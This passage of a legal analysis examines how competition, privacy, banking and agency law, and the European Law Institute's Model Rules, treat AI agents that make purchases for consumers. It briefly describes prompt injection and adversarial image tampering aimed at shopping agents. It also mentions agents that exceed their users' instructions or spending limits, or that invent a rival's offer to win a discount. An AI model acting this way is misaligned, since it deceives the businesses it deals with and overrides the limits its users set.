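AGCM found that Ryanair was dominant in scheduled passenger flights to and from Italy, on domestic and European routes (*Ryanair DAC and its parent company Ryanair Holdings plc fined*, 2025). Ryanair carried 38–40% of the passengers, a fairly low share for a dominant company, but AGCM also relied on the airline's rapid growth and the clear gap between its performance and its competitors'.

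AGCM described three phases of obstruction:

- From mid-April 2023, Ryanair rolled out facial recognition for people who had bought through agencies. (The Delaware evidence shows that it was already checking some passengers before then.)
- At the end of 2023, it blocked agencies' bookings completely or from time to time, including by rejecting their payment methods and deleting accounts in bulk.
- From early 2024, it pressed agencies to sign partnership agreements that restricted how they could combine its flights with other services. It kept blocking bookings periodically and called agencies that refused to sign "pirate OTAs" (online travel agencies).

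Together, these measures made it harder for agencies to sell a Ryanair flight with another airline's flight or a hotel, which left customers with fewer and poorer packages. AGCM found that the abuse lasted until at least April 2025, when Ryanair offered agencies a technical connection that could restore competition if properly implemented. It fined Ryanair €255,761,692.

AGCM treated the matter purely as a competition case and turned away four consumer groups whose complaints concerned the Italian consumer code. The decision therefore doesn't settle what a passenger can claim if an identity check makes her miss a flight or an agency keeps her refund. The case also didn't bring customers quick relief. AGCM opened it in September 2023 and decided in May 2024 that there was no urgent need for interim measures. Litigation over an inspection of Ryanair's Dublin offices then kept investigators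 from reading the copied documents until after 29 November 2024.

Ryanair has appealed to the regional administrative court in Lazio and expects the Italian appeals to take up to three years. Ferrari (2026), in *Ryanair readies for fightback in Italian antitrust row*, expected the airline to challenge the finding of abuse, the definition of the market and the size of the fine. In its annual results, Ryanair (2026) set aside €85 million, about a third of the fine, though it said its lawyers were confident of winning.

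Ryanair's best argument is a January 2024 ruling by the Milan Court of Appeal, which rejected abuse claims by the agencies Lastminute and Viaggiare. According to Ryanair, the court found that the airline's direct selling was justified and good for consumers. AGCM's decision may still be compatible with that ruling, because an airline can have good reasons for selling directly and still go too far when it deletes accounts linked to existing bookings.

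EU competition law may also limit a dominant shop's freedom to refuse AI agents. In *Alphabet v AGCM* (2025), Google had refused to make an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. The Court of Justice held that such a refusal can be an abuse of dominance if the company built its platform for outsiders to use. A real security threat or technical impossibility can justify the refusal. By analogy, a dominant marketplace that connects with some agents would need good evidence of a risk before excluding the rest.

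### What carries over to AI agents

Messages can be lost in almost the same way when an AI agent makes the booking. Ana's agent may give the hotel an email address that the provider created for the booking. If a flood then closes the hotel, the warning goes to the provider, and Ana may arrive without having seen it. The hotel should ask for an address or telephone number that reaches Ana herself, and test it with a short confirmation message soon after the booking. Under the reasoning in *Laudamotion*, a message to the agent would be enough only if Ana had expressly authorised the agent to receive it, though that case concerned flights.

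Refunds need similar care if the agent paid with a card number that belongs to the provider. The hotel should tell Ana directly how much it has refunded and to which card, so that she can pursue the provider if the money doesn't arrive. The risk is smaller when an agent works in Ana's own browser with her email address and card. Identity checks like Ryanair's would then burden her and benefit the hotel little.

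The objection to hidden mark-ups is weaker for most AI agents. A travel agency takes the customer's money and can add a margin before it pays the airline, but an AI agent usually uses the customer's money to pay the shop's own price. The agent's provider could still take a commission for choosing one hotel over another, and Ana would have as much reason to want to know about that as about an agency's fee.

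The agencies were also companies that Ryanair could identify, sue and license. The same is true of Meta and OpenAI, so a hotel could reasonably ask them to accept terms like Ryanair's on contact details, refunds and fees. But Ana could run free agent software on her own laptop, with no company behind it to sign an agreement. If the hotel admitted only agents whose providers had signed one, it would shut out her agent even if the agent gave the hotel her real email address and paid with her own card.

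## Laws that make a business deal with a representative

Amazon and Ryanair assumed they could choose which intermediaries to deal with, and in most markets businesses can. In a few areas, legislators have removed that choice. California companies must handle privacy requests that customers send through somebody else, European banks must open customers' accounts to licensed payment companies, and businesses in many American states must accept a valid power of attorney. Legislators wrote these laws with people and companies in mind, but they had to decide how much proof a business may demand and what it may do when it has doubts. A business dealing with an AI agent has to decide the same things.

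### Privacy requests in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above roughly $25 million and to companies that trade in the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, so it covers a large hotel chain but rarely a single guesthouse.

Suppose Ana lives in California and has often stayed with such a chain. She may ask what information it holds about her and have that information corrected or deleted. She may also tell the chain to stop selling her information or sharing it with advertisers (opting out), and to limit its use of sensitive details. She can make any of these requests through an authorized agent, a person or business she has permitted to make them for her.

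How much proof the chain may demand depends on how much harm an impostor could do. Someone who falsely claims to act for Ana could obtain a list of every night she has spent in the chain's hotels, or delete records she needs. For requests to know, correct or delete, the chain may therefore ask the authorized agent for Ana's signed permission. It may also require Ana herself to verify her identity or confirm that she gave the permission, under the regulation reproduced in Prighter's *Authorized Agents*. It may do none of this if she has given the authorized agent a power of attorney under California's probate law, but it may not require her to sign one.

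An impostor who opts Ana out of data sales does her little or no harm, so the chain may ask the agent only for her signed permission. An electronic signature is enough. If the agent doesn't supply the permission, the chain may deny the request, according to the regulation's text on myctrl.tools' *7026(j)*.

The chain may also deny an opt-out if it has a reasonable and documented belief that the request is fraudulent, but it must explain why. It may refuse to hand over or delete information if it can't verify whose information it is. If a customer asks what information it holds about them, it doesn't have to answer more than twice in twelve months. People rarely reach that limit, but an agent could easily send the same request every week.

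### The Honda case

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which enforces the Act, applied these rules to American Honda in March 2025. According to the CPPA's *Order of Decision* (2025), Honda used the same web form and checks for every kind of privacy request. Customers had to fill in at least eight fields, including a full address and phone number, although Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find someone in its database.

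Honda's privacy request form had a checkbox for authorized agents. When someone ticked it, Honda emailed or mailed the customer instructions and required her to confirm directly that she had given the agent permission. A business may require this confirmation for a request to delete, but not for a request to opt out or to limit the use of sensitive information, so the CPPA found that Honda had broken the law by requiring it for those requests.

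The findings covered 1 July to 23 September 2023. In that time, Honda made at least 119 people provide too much information, denied at least 20 requests by wrongly demanding verification, and made at least 14 customers confirm that they had authorized somebody to act for them. Honda agreed to pay $632,500, of which $382,500 related to those 153 people. That is $2,500 each, which Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* identifies as the maximum for an unintentional violation. Requiring the 14 confirmations therefore cost Honda $35,000. The order does not include a calculation for the remaining $250,000.

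Honda settled without admitting a violation, so no court has tested the agency's reading of the regulation, though it follows the text closely. The amount per customer should worry a business that receives thousands of such requests. Honda also had to stop demanding the confirmations and to collect the authorized agent's contact details as well as the customer's. A hotel that collected both sets of details for bookings would avoid some of the lost messages that troubled Ryanair's passengers.

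In May 2025 the CPPA fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because it had demanded proof of identity before processing opt-outs. The agency did not accept the retailer's reliance on an outside company's privacy software as an excuse. A hotel that buys a tool to screen out bots should expect the agency to reject the same excuse if the tool also discards valid privacy requests.

### Whether an AI agent can be an authorized agent

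The regulations, as reproduced by Prighter, define an authorized agent as "a natural person or a business entity". Software is neither, but its provider can qualify. For example, Consumer Reports' app Permission Slip sends privacy requests as its users' authorized agent. The definition does not prevent a provider from using AI to write and send such requests.

Ana would have to sign a permission that names the provider and shows that she authorized it to act for her. A clause deep in the provider's terms of service would be weak evidence of that. As an authorized agent, the provider would have to keep her information reasonably secure and could use it only to carry out her requests, to verify them or to prevent fraud. If Meta obtained Ana's hotel history this way, it could not use the history to choose her advertisements.

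If Ana runs the software on her own laptop and no company acts for her, the better view is that she is making the request herself. She needs no signed permission, just as she would need none to send a letter typed on a computer. The chain may still verify her identity before it deletes anything. If the software typed the request into the chat window instead of the privacy form, the chain must either process it or explain how to submit it properly.

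California already requires businesses to obey opt-out preference signals, such as Global Privacy Control, and exempts these signals from its signed-permission rule, so no proof of permission is needed. A customer's browser can automatically send the signal to every site she visits, as an instruction not to sell or share her information. Another California law will require browser makers to offer this setting from January 2027. The signal works well partly because it can express only one wish and a mistaken one does the customer almost no harm, neither of which is true of an instruction to buy.

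### Bank accounts in the European Union

The EU gives banks less freedom to turn representatives away than California gives businesses, even though an impostor can do far more damage in a bank account. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018, lets customers use two kinds of outside company with their online payment accounts. An account information provider reads balances and transactions, for example to run a budgeting app, and a payment initiation provider instructs the bank to make a transfer. The United Kingdom has kept similar rules since leaving the EU.

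These companies must obtain a licence from a national financial regulator or, if they only read account data, register with one. They also need insurance or a similar guarantee. Suppose Ana banks in Spain, her agent finds a refundable room for €195, and the agent's provider has a licence to initiate payments. Ana gives the provider her explicit consent. The provider must identify itself to the bank for every payment, normally with a digital certificate. The bank then checks that it is dealing with Ana, using at least two independent factors such as a password and her phone, and shows her the amount and the payee. The bank can skip this step for small payments and for payees she has marked as trusted.

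The provider may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction. It may not ask for more data than the payment requires, or use the data for anything else.

The bank must treat the order as it would one from Ana herself, particularly in timing, priority and charges, unless it has objective reasons for a difference. It also may not make access depend on a contract with the provider. A Spanish bank therefore can't insist on one, as Ryanair did, or on commercial terms like those Amazon wants from outside agents.

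Under the PSD2 technical standards, extra checks of the customer's consent can count as an obstacle to access. As in the Honda case, the bank may not wear the customer down with repeated confirmations. But it must still authenticate her, so it does not rely on the provider's word that she is there.

A bank may deny a provider access only for objectively justified and well-evidenced reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access by that provider. If Ana's bank finds that the provider has been starting payments its customers never approved, it may block the provider. It must tell Ana and give the reasons, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break another law. It must also report the incident to its regulator and restore access once the problem is gone. A general belief that AI agents are dangerous would not justify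 a block, nor would a loss of advertising income.

These rights belong to customers who use licensed or registered providers. If Ana's agent instead opens the bank's website with her password and poses as her, PSD2 gives its provider no right of access. The bank may block the agent, even if Ana asked for its help.

The payment check would also protect Ana only partly. If the agent chose a €260 room, she would see the price on her bank's screen and could refuse. But the screen, like a wallet's spending cap, doesn't cover cancellation terms, so she might well approve a cheaper non-refundable room.

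If Ana never approved the payment, the bank must refund her by the end of the next business day unless it suspects her of fraud. A provider that caused the loss must then compensate the bank. Ana can lose this protection if she has been grossly negligent with her security details, and the bank could argue that she was if she gave an agent both her password and control of her phone.

### The EU's replacement for PSD2

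The EU has almost finished replacing PSD2 with a new directive on licensing and a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025 (DLA Piper, *PSD3 and PSR*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on both laws by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the regulation on 1 December, and Parliament has listed its final vote for 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so PSD2 should govern access to accounts until at least the second half of 2028.

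Under the new text, outside providers keep their right of access, and banks take on more specific duties about the quality and reliability of the connection, as Zammit and Savona explain. Banks will generally have to offer a dedicated interface for this access. They will also have to give customers a dashboard that shows which providers have access to their data and lets them withdraw or restore it, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Ana could then use her bank's app to cut off a provider, without needing the provider or the agent to cooperate.

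Customers will also be able to set a maximum amount per payment or per period, and the bank may not change these limits on its own. If Ana raises a limit through the app or by phone, the higher limit will by default take effect four hours later. The Portugal Brief describes the delay as a defence against fraudsters who talk people into raising their limits. The delay would work equally well against an agent that raised the limit to complete a purchase, if Ana received a message and read it in time.

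The regulation's best-known reform will require banks to refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. It will not help a customer whose agent makes a mistake, such as picking the wrong hotel room, because that involves no impersonation.

### The American rule on financial data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives American consumers a right to their financial data in electronic form. The Act defines "consumer" to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue a final rule implementing this right until October 2024.

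According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule covered banks with at least $850 million in assets and certain other companies. They would have had to give customers and authorized third parties up to 24 months of transactions, along with account terms and personal account information. A third party needed the customer's signed authorization. It could collect data for only a year before it had to ask again, and could use the data only for the service the customer had requested. The bank could ask the customer to confirm which accounts and data to share, and could refuse access over a specific security risk if it applied the same standard to everyone.

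For Ana, this right is narrower than the European one. An agent's provider could use it to check whether she can afford a $260 room. The rule also covered the account details needed for a payment, but unlike PSD2, it did not require a bank to accept payment orders from the provider as if they came from her.

Several banks and banking organisations sued, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its powers. The CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* notes that a federal court in Kentucky suspended the compliance dates on 29 October 2025. The court also barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency had finished reconsidering it, according to FindKnowDo's *Court Pauses CFPB’s "Open Banking" Rule Pending Reconsideration*. The first deadline, 1 April 2026, therefore passed with no duty in force. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes the result as "a rule that exists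 on paper, but not in practice". The statute still grants the right, but subject to the CFPB's rules, so a customer has little to enforce in the meantime.

The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) notice reopened the question of who may count as a consumer's "representative", which matters to agent providers. If only someone with a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the customer's interests first, qualifies, many technology companies would fall outside the law unless they accepted that duty. Their customers might be better off if they did.

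The agency also asked in the notice whether banks may charge for access, which the 2024 rule prohibited. Banks argue that secure connections cost money and that the companies profiting from them should pay. Financial technology companies answer that the data belongs to the customer and that a bank could use fees to price out its competitors. Without waiting for the result, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had reached agreements by November 2025 under which the main companies that collect account data for apps would pay for access.

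In August 2026, the CFPB sent a new open banking proposal to the White House for review but did not publish its contents (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026)). In June, the law firm Ballard Spahr had reported that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge for data requests after a certain number of free ones, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. This arrangement could suit a budgeting app that updates once a day but hurt an agent that checks the balance before every purchase. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

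With the rule suspended, American banks have decided for themselves how to treat agents. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October 2026 that the bank would not let just any outside agent into customers' accounts, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026). The bank has blocked some services that use customers' shared login details to let agents move money. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an Axios report that some agents appeared to have exceeded their customers' instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Other large banks have also imposed restrictions, and lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

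A European bank could also block a service that logs in with customers' passwords and hides its identity, but it would have to admit the same company once it had a licence and identified itself. JPMorgan, by contrast, can decide which agents to admit and, for now, what to charge them.

### Powers of attorney

Most people who need someone else to deal with a business for a long time use a power of attorney, a document in which a principal gives someone else the authority to act for her. The Uniform Law Commission wrote the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006) to stop banks and other businesses from rejecting valid powers of attorney. Businesses often rejected them because the customer had not used the business's own form. More than half of the American states have adopted the act in some form.

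Suppose Ana signs a power of attorney in front of a notary, who confirms her identity. The document lets Ben manage her money and travel. Ben then asks a hotel chain to cancel her bookings and refund a deposit. The chain has seven business days to accept the document or request more information. It may ask Ben to certify facts under penalty of perjury, such as that Ana has not revoked his authority. It may also request an English translation if it needs one, or a lawyer's opinion if it explains in writing why. It must accept the document within five business days of receiving what it requested, and it may not demand a different form of power of attorney. The Act also offers states a narrower version, in which these duties apply only to a standard form set out in the statute.

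The chain may refuse if it knows that Ana has ended the power, if Ben won't provide the certification, or if it believes in good faith that the document is invalid or doesn't cover what he wants to do. It may also refuse if it has reported, or knows that someone else has reported, a suspicion that Ben is abusing Ana. If it refuses without a valid reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs.

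In return, the Act protects a business that accepts a notarised document in good faith. If Ben exceeds his authority and the chain doesn't know it, the chain can treat his act as Ana's. Her signed document is also the evidence the chain would need to show apparent authority. Ana can best protect herself by writing any spending limit into the document, where the chain can read it.

The Act doesn't oblige anyone to start doing business with Ana. If a hotel could decline a booking from her, it could also decline that booking from Ben. The Act helps most where she already has an account, a booking or money to recover.

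Ana can't give a power of attorney to software, but in principle she could give one to the company that provides her agent and let it carry out the work with AI. Few customers would visit a notary to book a room, and few providers would want the appointment. The holder must act in good faith, within the authority granted and, unless the document provides otherwise, loyally for Ana's benefit. A provider that took commissions from hotels would have a conflict of interest.

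### Proof, refusal, deadlines and liability compared

The table leaves out the American rule on financial data because no bank currently has to follow it.

| | California privacy requests | EU account access (PSD2) | Uniform Power of Attorney Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Signed permission; for requests to know, correct or delete, also a check with the customer | The provider's identification, plus authentication of the customer by her bank | Notarised document; sworn certification on request |
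| Permitted refusal | No signed permission, failed verification or documented suspicion of fraud | Evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access by that provider | Known revocation, good-faith doubt about validity or authority, or suspected abuse |
| Deadline | 15 business days for requests to opt out or to limit the use of sensitive information; 45 days for requests to know, correct or delete, extendable to 90 | The same speed as the customer's own orders | Seven business days to accept or ask for more, then five after the reply |
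| Liability | Fines for the business; no private lawsuit over an ignored request | The bank refunds unauthorized payments and recovers from a provider at fault | Court order and legal costs for wrongful refusal; protection for good-faith acceptance |

Only the European banking rules are fast enough for online purchases. A business can take up to twelve business days to deal with a power of attorney, plus the time Ben needs to reply, which is tolerable for closing an account but too slow for booking a room tonight. Banks can move faster because a regulator has examined the provider in advance and the customer approves the payment herself. This requires a licensing system with supervisors, certificates and insurance, which would be hard to justify for ordinary hotel bookings.

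The liability rules also explain why the duties to accept representatives differ. A European bank can recover its loss from an insured provider that causes an unauthorized payment, and an American business that honours a power of attorney in good faith can hold the principal to the transaction. A hotel that accepts an agent's guest booking has neither protection, since it may not know who the provider is and Ana's bank may reverse the payment. Legislators who wanted to make hotels accept agents would have to decide who bears that loss.

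None of these laws requires the hotel to take a booking from Ana's agent today, and they give little help to a customer who runs free software on her own laptop. The hotel chain must answer the privacy requests she sends through the software, because they are her own. But PSD2 protects access through licensed or registered companies, and a power of attorney needs a person or company to hold it. If Ana wants her bank to be obliged to deal with her agent, she needs a company behind the software, even if she would trust it more without one.

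## The European Law Institute's rules for consumers' digital assistants

The laws on privacy requests, bank accounts and powers of attorney each require a business to deal with a representative for a narrow purpose. The European Law Institute has proposed broader rules for any purchase a consumer makes through an AI agent. These would include a right to use an agent, and a business could refuse the agent only for good reason. The Institute is an independent non-profit organisation in Vienna that drafts model laws for Europe but can't legislate. Its proposals bind a hotel only if a parliament enacts them or the hotel accepts them in a contract.

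The European Law Institute's interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), sets out eight principles and suggests amendments to EU directives. It describes some of these suggestions as provisional, and little market data was available because few consumers could yet buy anything through an agent. The Institute's members adopted the final text, the Model Rules, on 15 April 2025. It has 25 articles with commentaries, according to the Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* records that groups representing consumers and retailers followed the project as observers.

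The Institute uses "digital assistant" to mean software that takes steps towards negotiating, making or performing a contract. The term covers both an agent such as Muse and a coffee machine that reorders its own pods.

### The customer keeps her rights

Suppose Ana's agent books her a hotel room. Under the 2023 principles, the agent's acts count as Ana's, so the contract is between her and the hotel. It is an ordinary consumer contract, and she has the same rights as a guest who booked without an agent.

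The European Law Institute argues that consumer law still protects a customer who uses a capable agent, citing decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Costea v Volksbank* (2015), the Court held that a lawyer who borrowed money for purposes outside his profession could be a consumer, whatever he knew about contracts. A hotel might object that consumer law is meant for people who know less than the seller, but if a customer's own expertise doesn't affect her protection, her software's expertise shouldn't either.

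The agent can still affect how much compensation Ana gets. Suppose the hotel's page leaves out a compulsory cleaning fee, but the agent finds the fee on another site and books anyway. Ana would struggle to show that the omission caused her any loss, because the agent took the fee into account when it booked. A regulator could still penalise the hotel, which seems right because other guests read the same page without an agent.

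### Information that only the agent reads

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires an online seller to give the customer certain information before she is bound, including the main features of the purchase and the total price. In the Institute's view, the hotel owes this information in full even if only the agent will process it, because the directive obliges a seller to provide it whether or not the customer reads it. Agents also differ in what they can find for themselves, and their language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. A hotel therefore can't leave out its cancellation terms on the assumption that a good agent would find them.

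The Institute would also require businesses to provide the information in a form that software can read, alongside the version for people. It suggested a penalty for contract terms that don't meet this requirement. If the hotel's cancellation terms appeared only in a form the agent could not process, they would not become part of the contract unless Ana had a chance to review them herself before the contract took effect. A small hotel could usually comply by putting the terms in plain text on the booking page.

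In practice, this scheme would avoid much of the dispute over Pinsent Masons' stricter reading of UK law, under which giving the seller's information only to the agent is probably not enough. The Institute expects an agent to notify the customer before committing her to a contract, and that notice could include the seller's information. She would receive the information again in the confirmation that EU law requires after an online purchase.

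An agent may also pick up information that the hotel never supplied. The European Law Institute would attribute such information to Ana only if she could see it too, for example in a log. If her agent read a guest review about building work next door and kept no record, the hotel couldn't argue that she had known about the noise. American agency law is harsher on a customer who uses a human assistant, because it generally treats her as knowing what the assistant knows. If the agent relies on false information it found elsewhere, Ana's claim is against the agent provider, not the hotel.

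#### The order button

Under article 8 of the Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must ensure that the customer explicitly acknowledges that her order obliges her to pay. If she orders by clicking a button, its label must make this clear. A customer is not bound by an order if the seller broke this rule.

In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the Court of Justice applied the rule to a hotel booking. A man reserved four double rooms in Germany through Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking" in German, but never arrived. The hotel demanded €2,240 in cancellation fees. The Court held that only the words on the button counted, not the rest of the booking process, and left the German court to decide whether those words were clear enough.

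It is unclear how this rule applies to an agent. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), Christoph Busch asks whether an agent can make the acknowledgement or whether the customer must confirm separately. Busch was one of the four professors who led the Institute's project. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which have a commercial interest in the answer.

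The uncertainty is smaller when the agent uses the hotel's website. The hotel has displayed a properly labelled button, and the agent's click counts as Ana's if the law attributes the agent's acts to her. An order sent through a commerce protocol involves no button. If a court decided that nobody had acknowledged the duty to pay, Ana could refuse to honour the booking, even though the agent had followed her instructions. American law gives her no comparable right. Busch wants EU legislators to clarify that an agent can give the acknowledgement. Until they do, a European hotel that takes orders by protocol would be prudent to obtain Ana's own confirmation.

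Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal button for purchases that the customer has a right to cancel. An agent connected by protocol can't press this button either, so Busch raises the possibility of an equivalent command for software. He also suggests that sellers may eventually have to disclose more to agents, because an agent could read all of the compulsory information that overwhelms people and show each customer the parts that matter to her.

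### The proposed right to use an agent

The interim report's fourth principle would change the relationship between businesses and agents the most. Consumers would be free to use agents. A business could not prohibit agents in a general, arbitrary or unjustified way, block them by technical means without justification, or treat customers who use them worse than customers who don't. The Institute is concerned about discrimination in the market between people who have an agent's help and people who don't.

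The principle would affect contract terms through the EU's directive on unfair terms, which lists terms that courts should regard with suspicion. The European Law Institute proposed adding terms that prohibit agents, require customers to use one, allow only agents the business has chosen, or apply different conditions to customers who use one. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, so eBay's ban on "buy-for-me agents" and Amazon's claim that it can exclude any agent at its sole discretion would be hard to enforce against European customers.

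Under the proposal, a hotel would also have to make its website reasonably usable by agents. The Institute expects businesses to adapt CAPTCHAs, and it envisions a technical signal that an agent could use to show it is helping a human customer. A hotel could break the rule by using an overly strict bot filter, even if its terms never mentioned agents.

#### Exceptions for overload, tickets and small firms

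A business could keep agents out if it had a good reason. The interim report's example is a website overloaded by too many agents visiting at once. A temporary limit on requests would solve that problem, so overload would rarely justify a permanent ban. The drafters also accept that some laws already restrict automated buying. EU law, for instance, prohibits traders from reselling event tickets they bought by using software to get round purchase limits.

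The third exception concerns cost, because the Institute did not want small and medium-sized firms to have to rebuild their systems for every agent a customer might use. This exception is in some tension with the duty to make websites agent-friendly, and the interim report left the details to the second stage. According to the European Law Institute, the final Model Rules scale businesses' obligations to their size.

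These exceptions do not mention security, the reason large companies most often give for refusing agents. Evidence that an agent exposes customers' passwords would surely count as a good reason. Lost advertising income would be much harder to defend, because it would justify almost any shop in refusing almost any agent. Under the principle, Amazon would therefore have had to prove its security objections to Muse instead of just stating them.

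The interim report set aside agents that customers build themselves or assemble from open-source software. This matters because a right limited to commercial products would again leave out a customer who runs free software on her own laptop. A business can reasonably ask who will fix such an agent if it malfunctions, but has little reason to refuse one that behaves like any other visitor.

### Disclosure that an agent is in use

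Under the Institute's rules, consumers would have the right to use an agent, but both they and businesses would have to disclose when they were using one. The hotel would have to tell Ana if she was dealing with its AI, and her agent would have to identify itself to the hotel. Without the agent's disclosure, the hotel couldn't know when an exception applied.

Together, these two principles are a sensible compromise for the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Comet would have to identify itself, and Amazon would then need a justification to refuse it.

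Ana may not know which hotels her agent has contacted, so she could hardly inform each of them. The European Law Institute therefore preferred to make the agent's provider build disclosure into the software, and the provider would be liable if the agent failed to identify itself. A duty on customers would also have been difficult to penalise, since cancelling Ana's booking over a missing line of text would be disproportionate.

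#### California's bot law

The interim report offers California's bot law as a possible model, describing it as requiring anyone who uses a bot to communicate with another person online to disclose the bot. The law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, and only if the user intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who discloses the bot is not liable.

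An ordinary booking by Ana's agent does not meet those conditions. The hotel company counts as a "person", but the agent gives it a real name, real dates and a valid card, so nobody is deceiving it about the content of the order. The statute also defines a bot as an online account where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person, so a loyalty account that Ana mostly uses herself is not a bot.

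The law might apply to an agent that poses as a human in the hotel's chat window and invents a rival's offer to get a discount. Even then, somebody would have to prove that the agent's user, Ana, meant to deceive the hotel, and she may not have known that her agent would lie.

#### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that provides an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

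Legislators were mainly thinking of chatbots that serve the public, but the wording also covers a business's employees. If Ana's agent phones the front desk with a realistic synthetic voice, the receptionist is a person interacting directly with an AI system. On the most natural reading, the provider must make sure the receptionist finds out. The same applies if the agent exchanges messages with an employee. Free and open-source software is not exempt from article 50, but the duty falls on whoever provides the software, not on a customer who merely uses it.

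On the hotel's website, the agent fills in a form and a booking engine processes it. No human takes part on the hotel's side, so article 50 does not require the provider to inform anyone. The article protects people from mistaking a machine for a person, whereas a shop usually wants to know about an agent to manage security or sales. A business can demand disclosure in its terms of use, as Amazon does, but neither the Californian nor the European law requires an agent to reveal itself in an ordinary online purchase.

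### Protection from manipulation

EU consumer law already prohibits sellers from misleading or pressuring consumers. The interim report's sixth principle would extend that protection to consumers' agents. Its examples include prompt injection and the "adversarial attack", in which someone alters data so that software misclassifies it. For instance, a hotel could change a photograph in ways no guest would notice, so that an agent recorded a sea view for a room that overlooks a car park.

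The Institute also suggested design rules that would require providers to build in defences. Both duties are needed because no provider can anticipate every trick, and a weak defence should not excuse the hotel that planted one.

Three years later, Busch still considered the lack of any EU provision protecting agents themselves from manipulation one of the most urgent gaps in the law. He regards it as plausible but unproven that agents are immune to some of the pressure that works on people, such as a button that shames them for declining an offer.

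### When the agent does something unexpected

In 2023 the Institute proposed attributing to the customer everything an agent did, including decisions its developers had not anticipated. If the agent ignored Ana's €200 limit and booked a room for €260, she would be bound by the booking unless national law on mistake released her. She could then claim against the agent's provider for supplying defective software.

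The Institute thought this was fair only if customers had real control over their agents. Customers would have to be able to set limits, such as a maximum price or a list of approved shops, and to suspend the agent or switch it off. They would also need a chance to stop a contract before it became binding.

#### Confirming or objecting before the purchase

Article 6 of the final Model Rules deals with that opportunity. Marie Jull Sørensen, another of the reporters, explained it at a June 2025 event summarised in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). A provider must build in a confirmation step or an objection step, or allow customers to opt out entirely. With a confirmation step, the agent finds the €260 room and waits for Ana's approval. With an objection step, it tells her it is about to book and goes ahead unless she stops it.

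The 2023 interim report had favoured letting users object to a purchase over requiring their approval, because an agent that asks permission every time saves its user little effort. That approach works for coffee pods but is riskier for a hotel room. The user may be asleep or on a plane when the agent's message arrives, and under the interim report's proposal, they would have been bound by a contract they failed to stop.

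The Institute considered giving customers a period to cancel after the purchase instead, but decided that this would largely duplicate existing law, because EU consumers can already withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days. Hotel bookings for specific dates are an exception, so the message beforehand may be Ana's only chance to avoid paying. In 2023, the Institute said legislators could address this by shortening the list of exceptions.

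The timing of this check matters to the hotel because, if the agent submits the order before asking Ana, the hotel has to hold a room for a customer who may still say no. An agent provider could avoid this by always having the agent ask first, so that the hotel receives a final decision, but the room might sell out while Ana decides.

#### Acts that are not attributed to the customer

Article 22 contains the largest known change from 2023. It limits the attribution of an agent's actions to the customer when the agent departs from what could reasonably be expected of it, for example after a malfunction. The interim report had left such cases to national contract law and to the customer's claim against her provider.

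Much will depend on what the customer could reasonably expect. Ana has a strong case if she set a €200 limit in the agent's settings and it spent €260, but a weaker one if she asked for "somewhere nice and not too expensive". The provider's assurances should matter too. Given Meta's promise about authorization, a customer could reasonably expect Muse not to buy anything she had never approved. If an agent showed her the price and terms and she let the booking proceed, she could hardly call it unexpected.

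This is more generous to customers than the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. It also appears more generous than article 8 of the UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting because, according to the Institute's summary, article 22 looks at how the agent behaved rather than what the hotel knew.

The hotel could then lose a sale through no fault of its own. The last chapter of the Model Rules, on agent providers' liability to third parties, may soften that result. A hotel that could recover its loss from the provider would have less reason to fear agents. The provider chose the software's design and is better able than Ana or the hotel to test it, repair it and insure against its mistakes.

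#### Conflicts of interest and warnings

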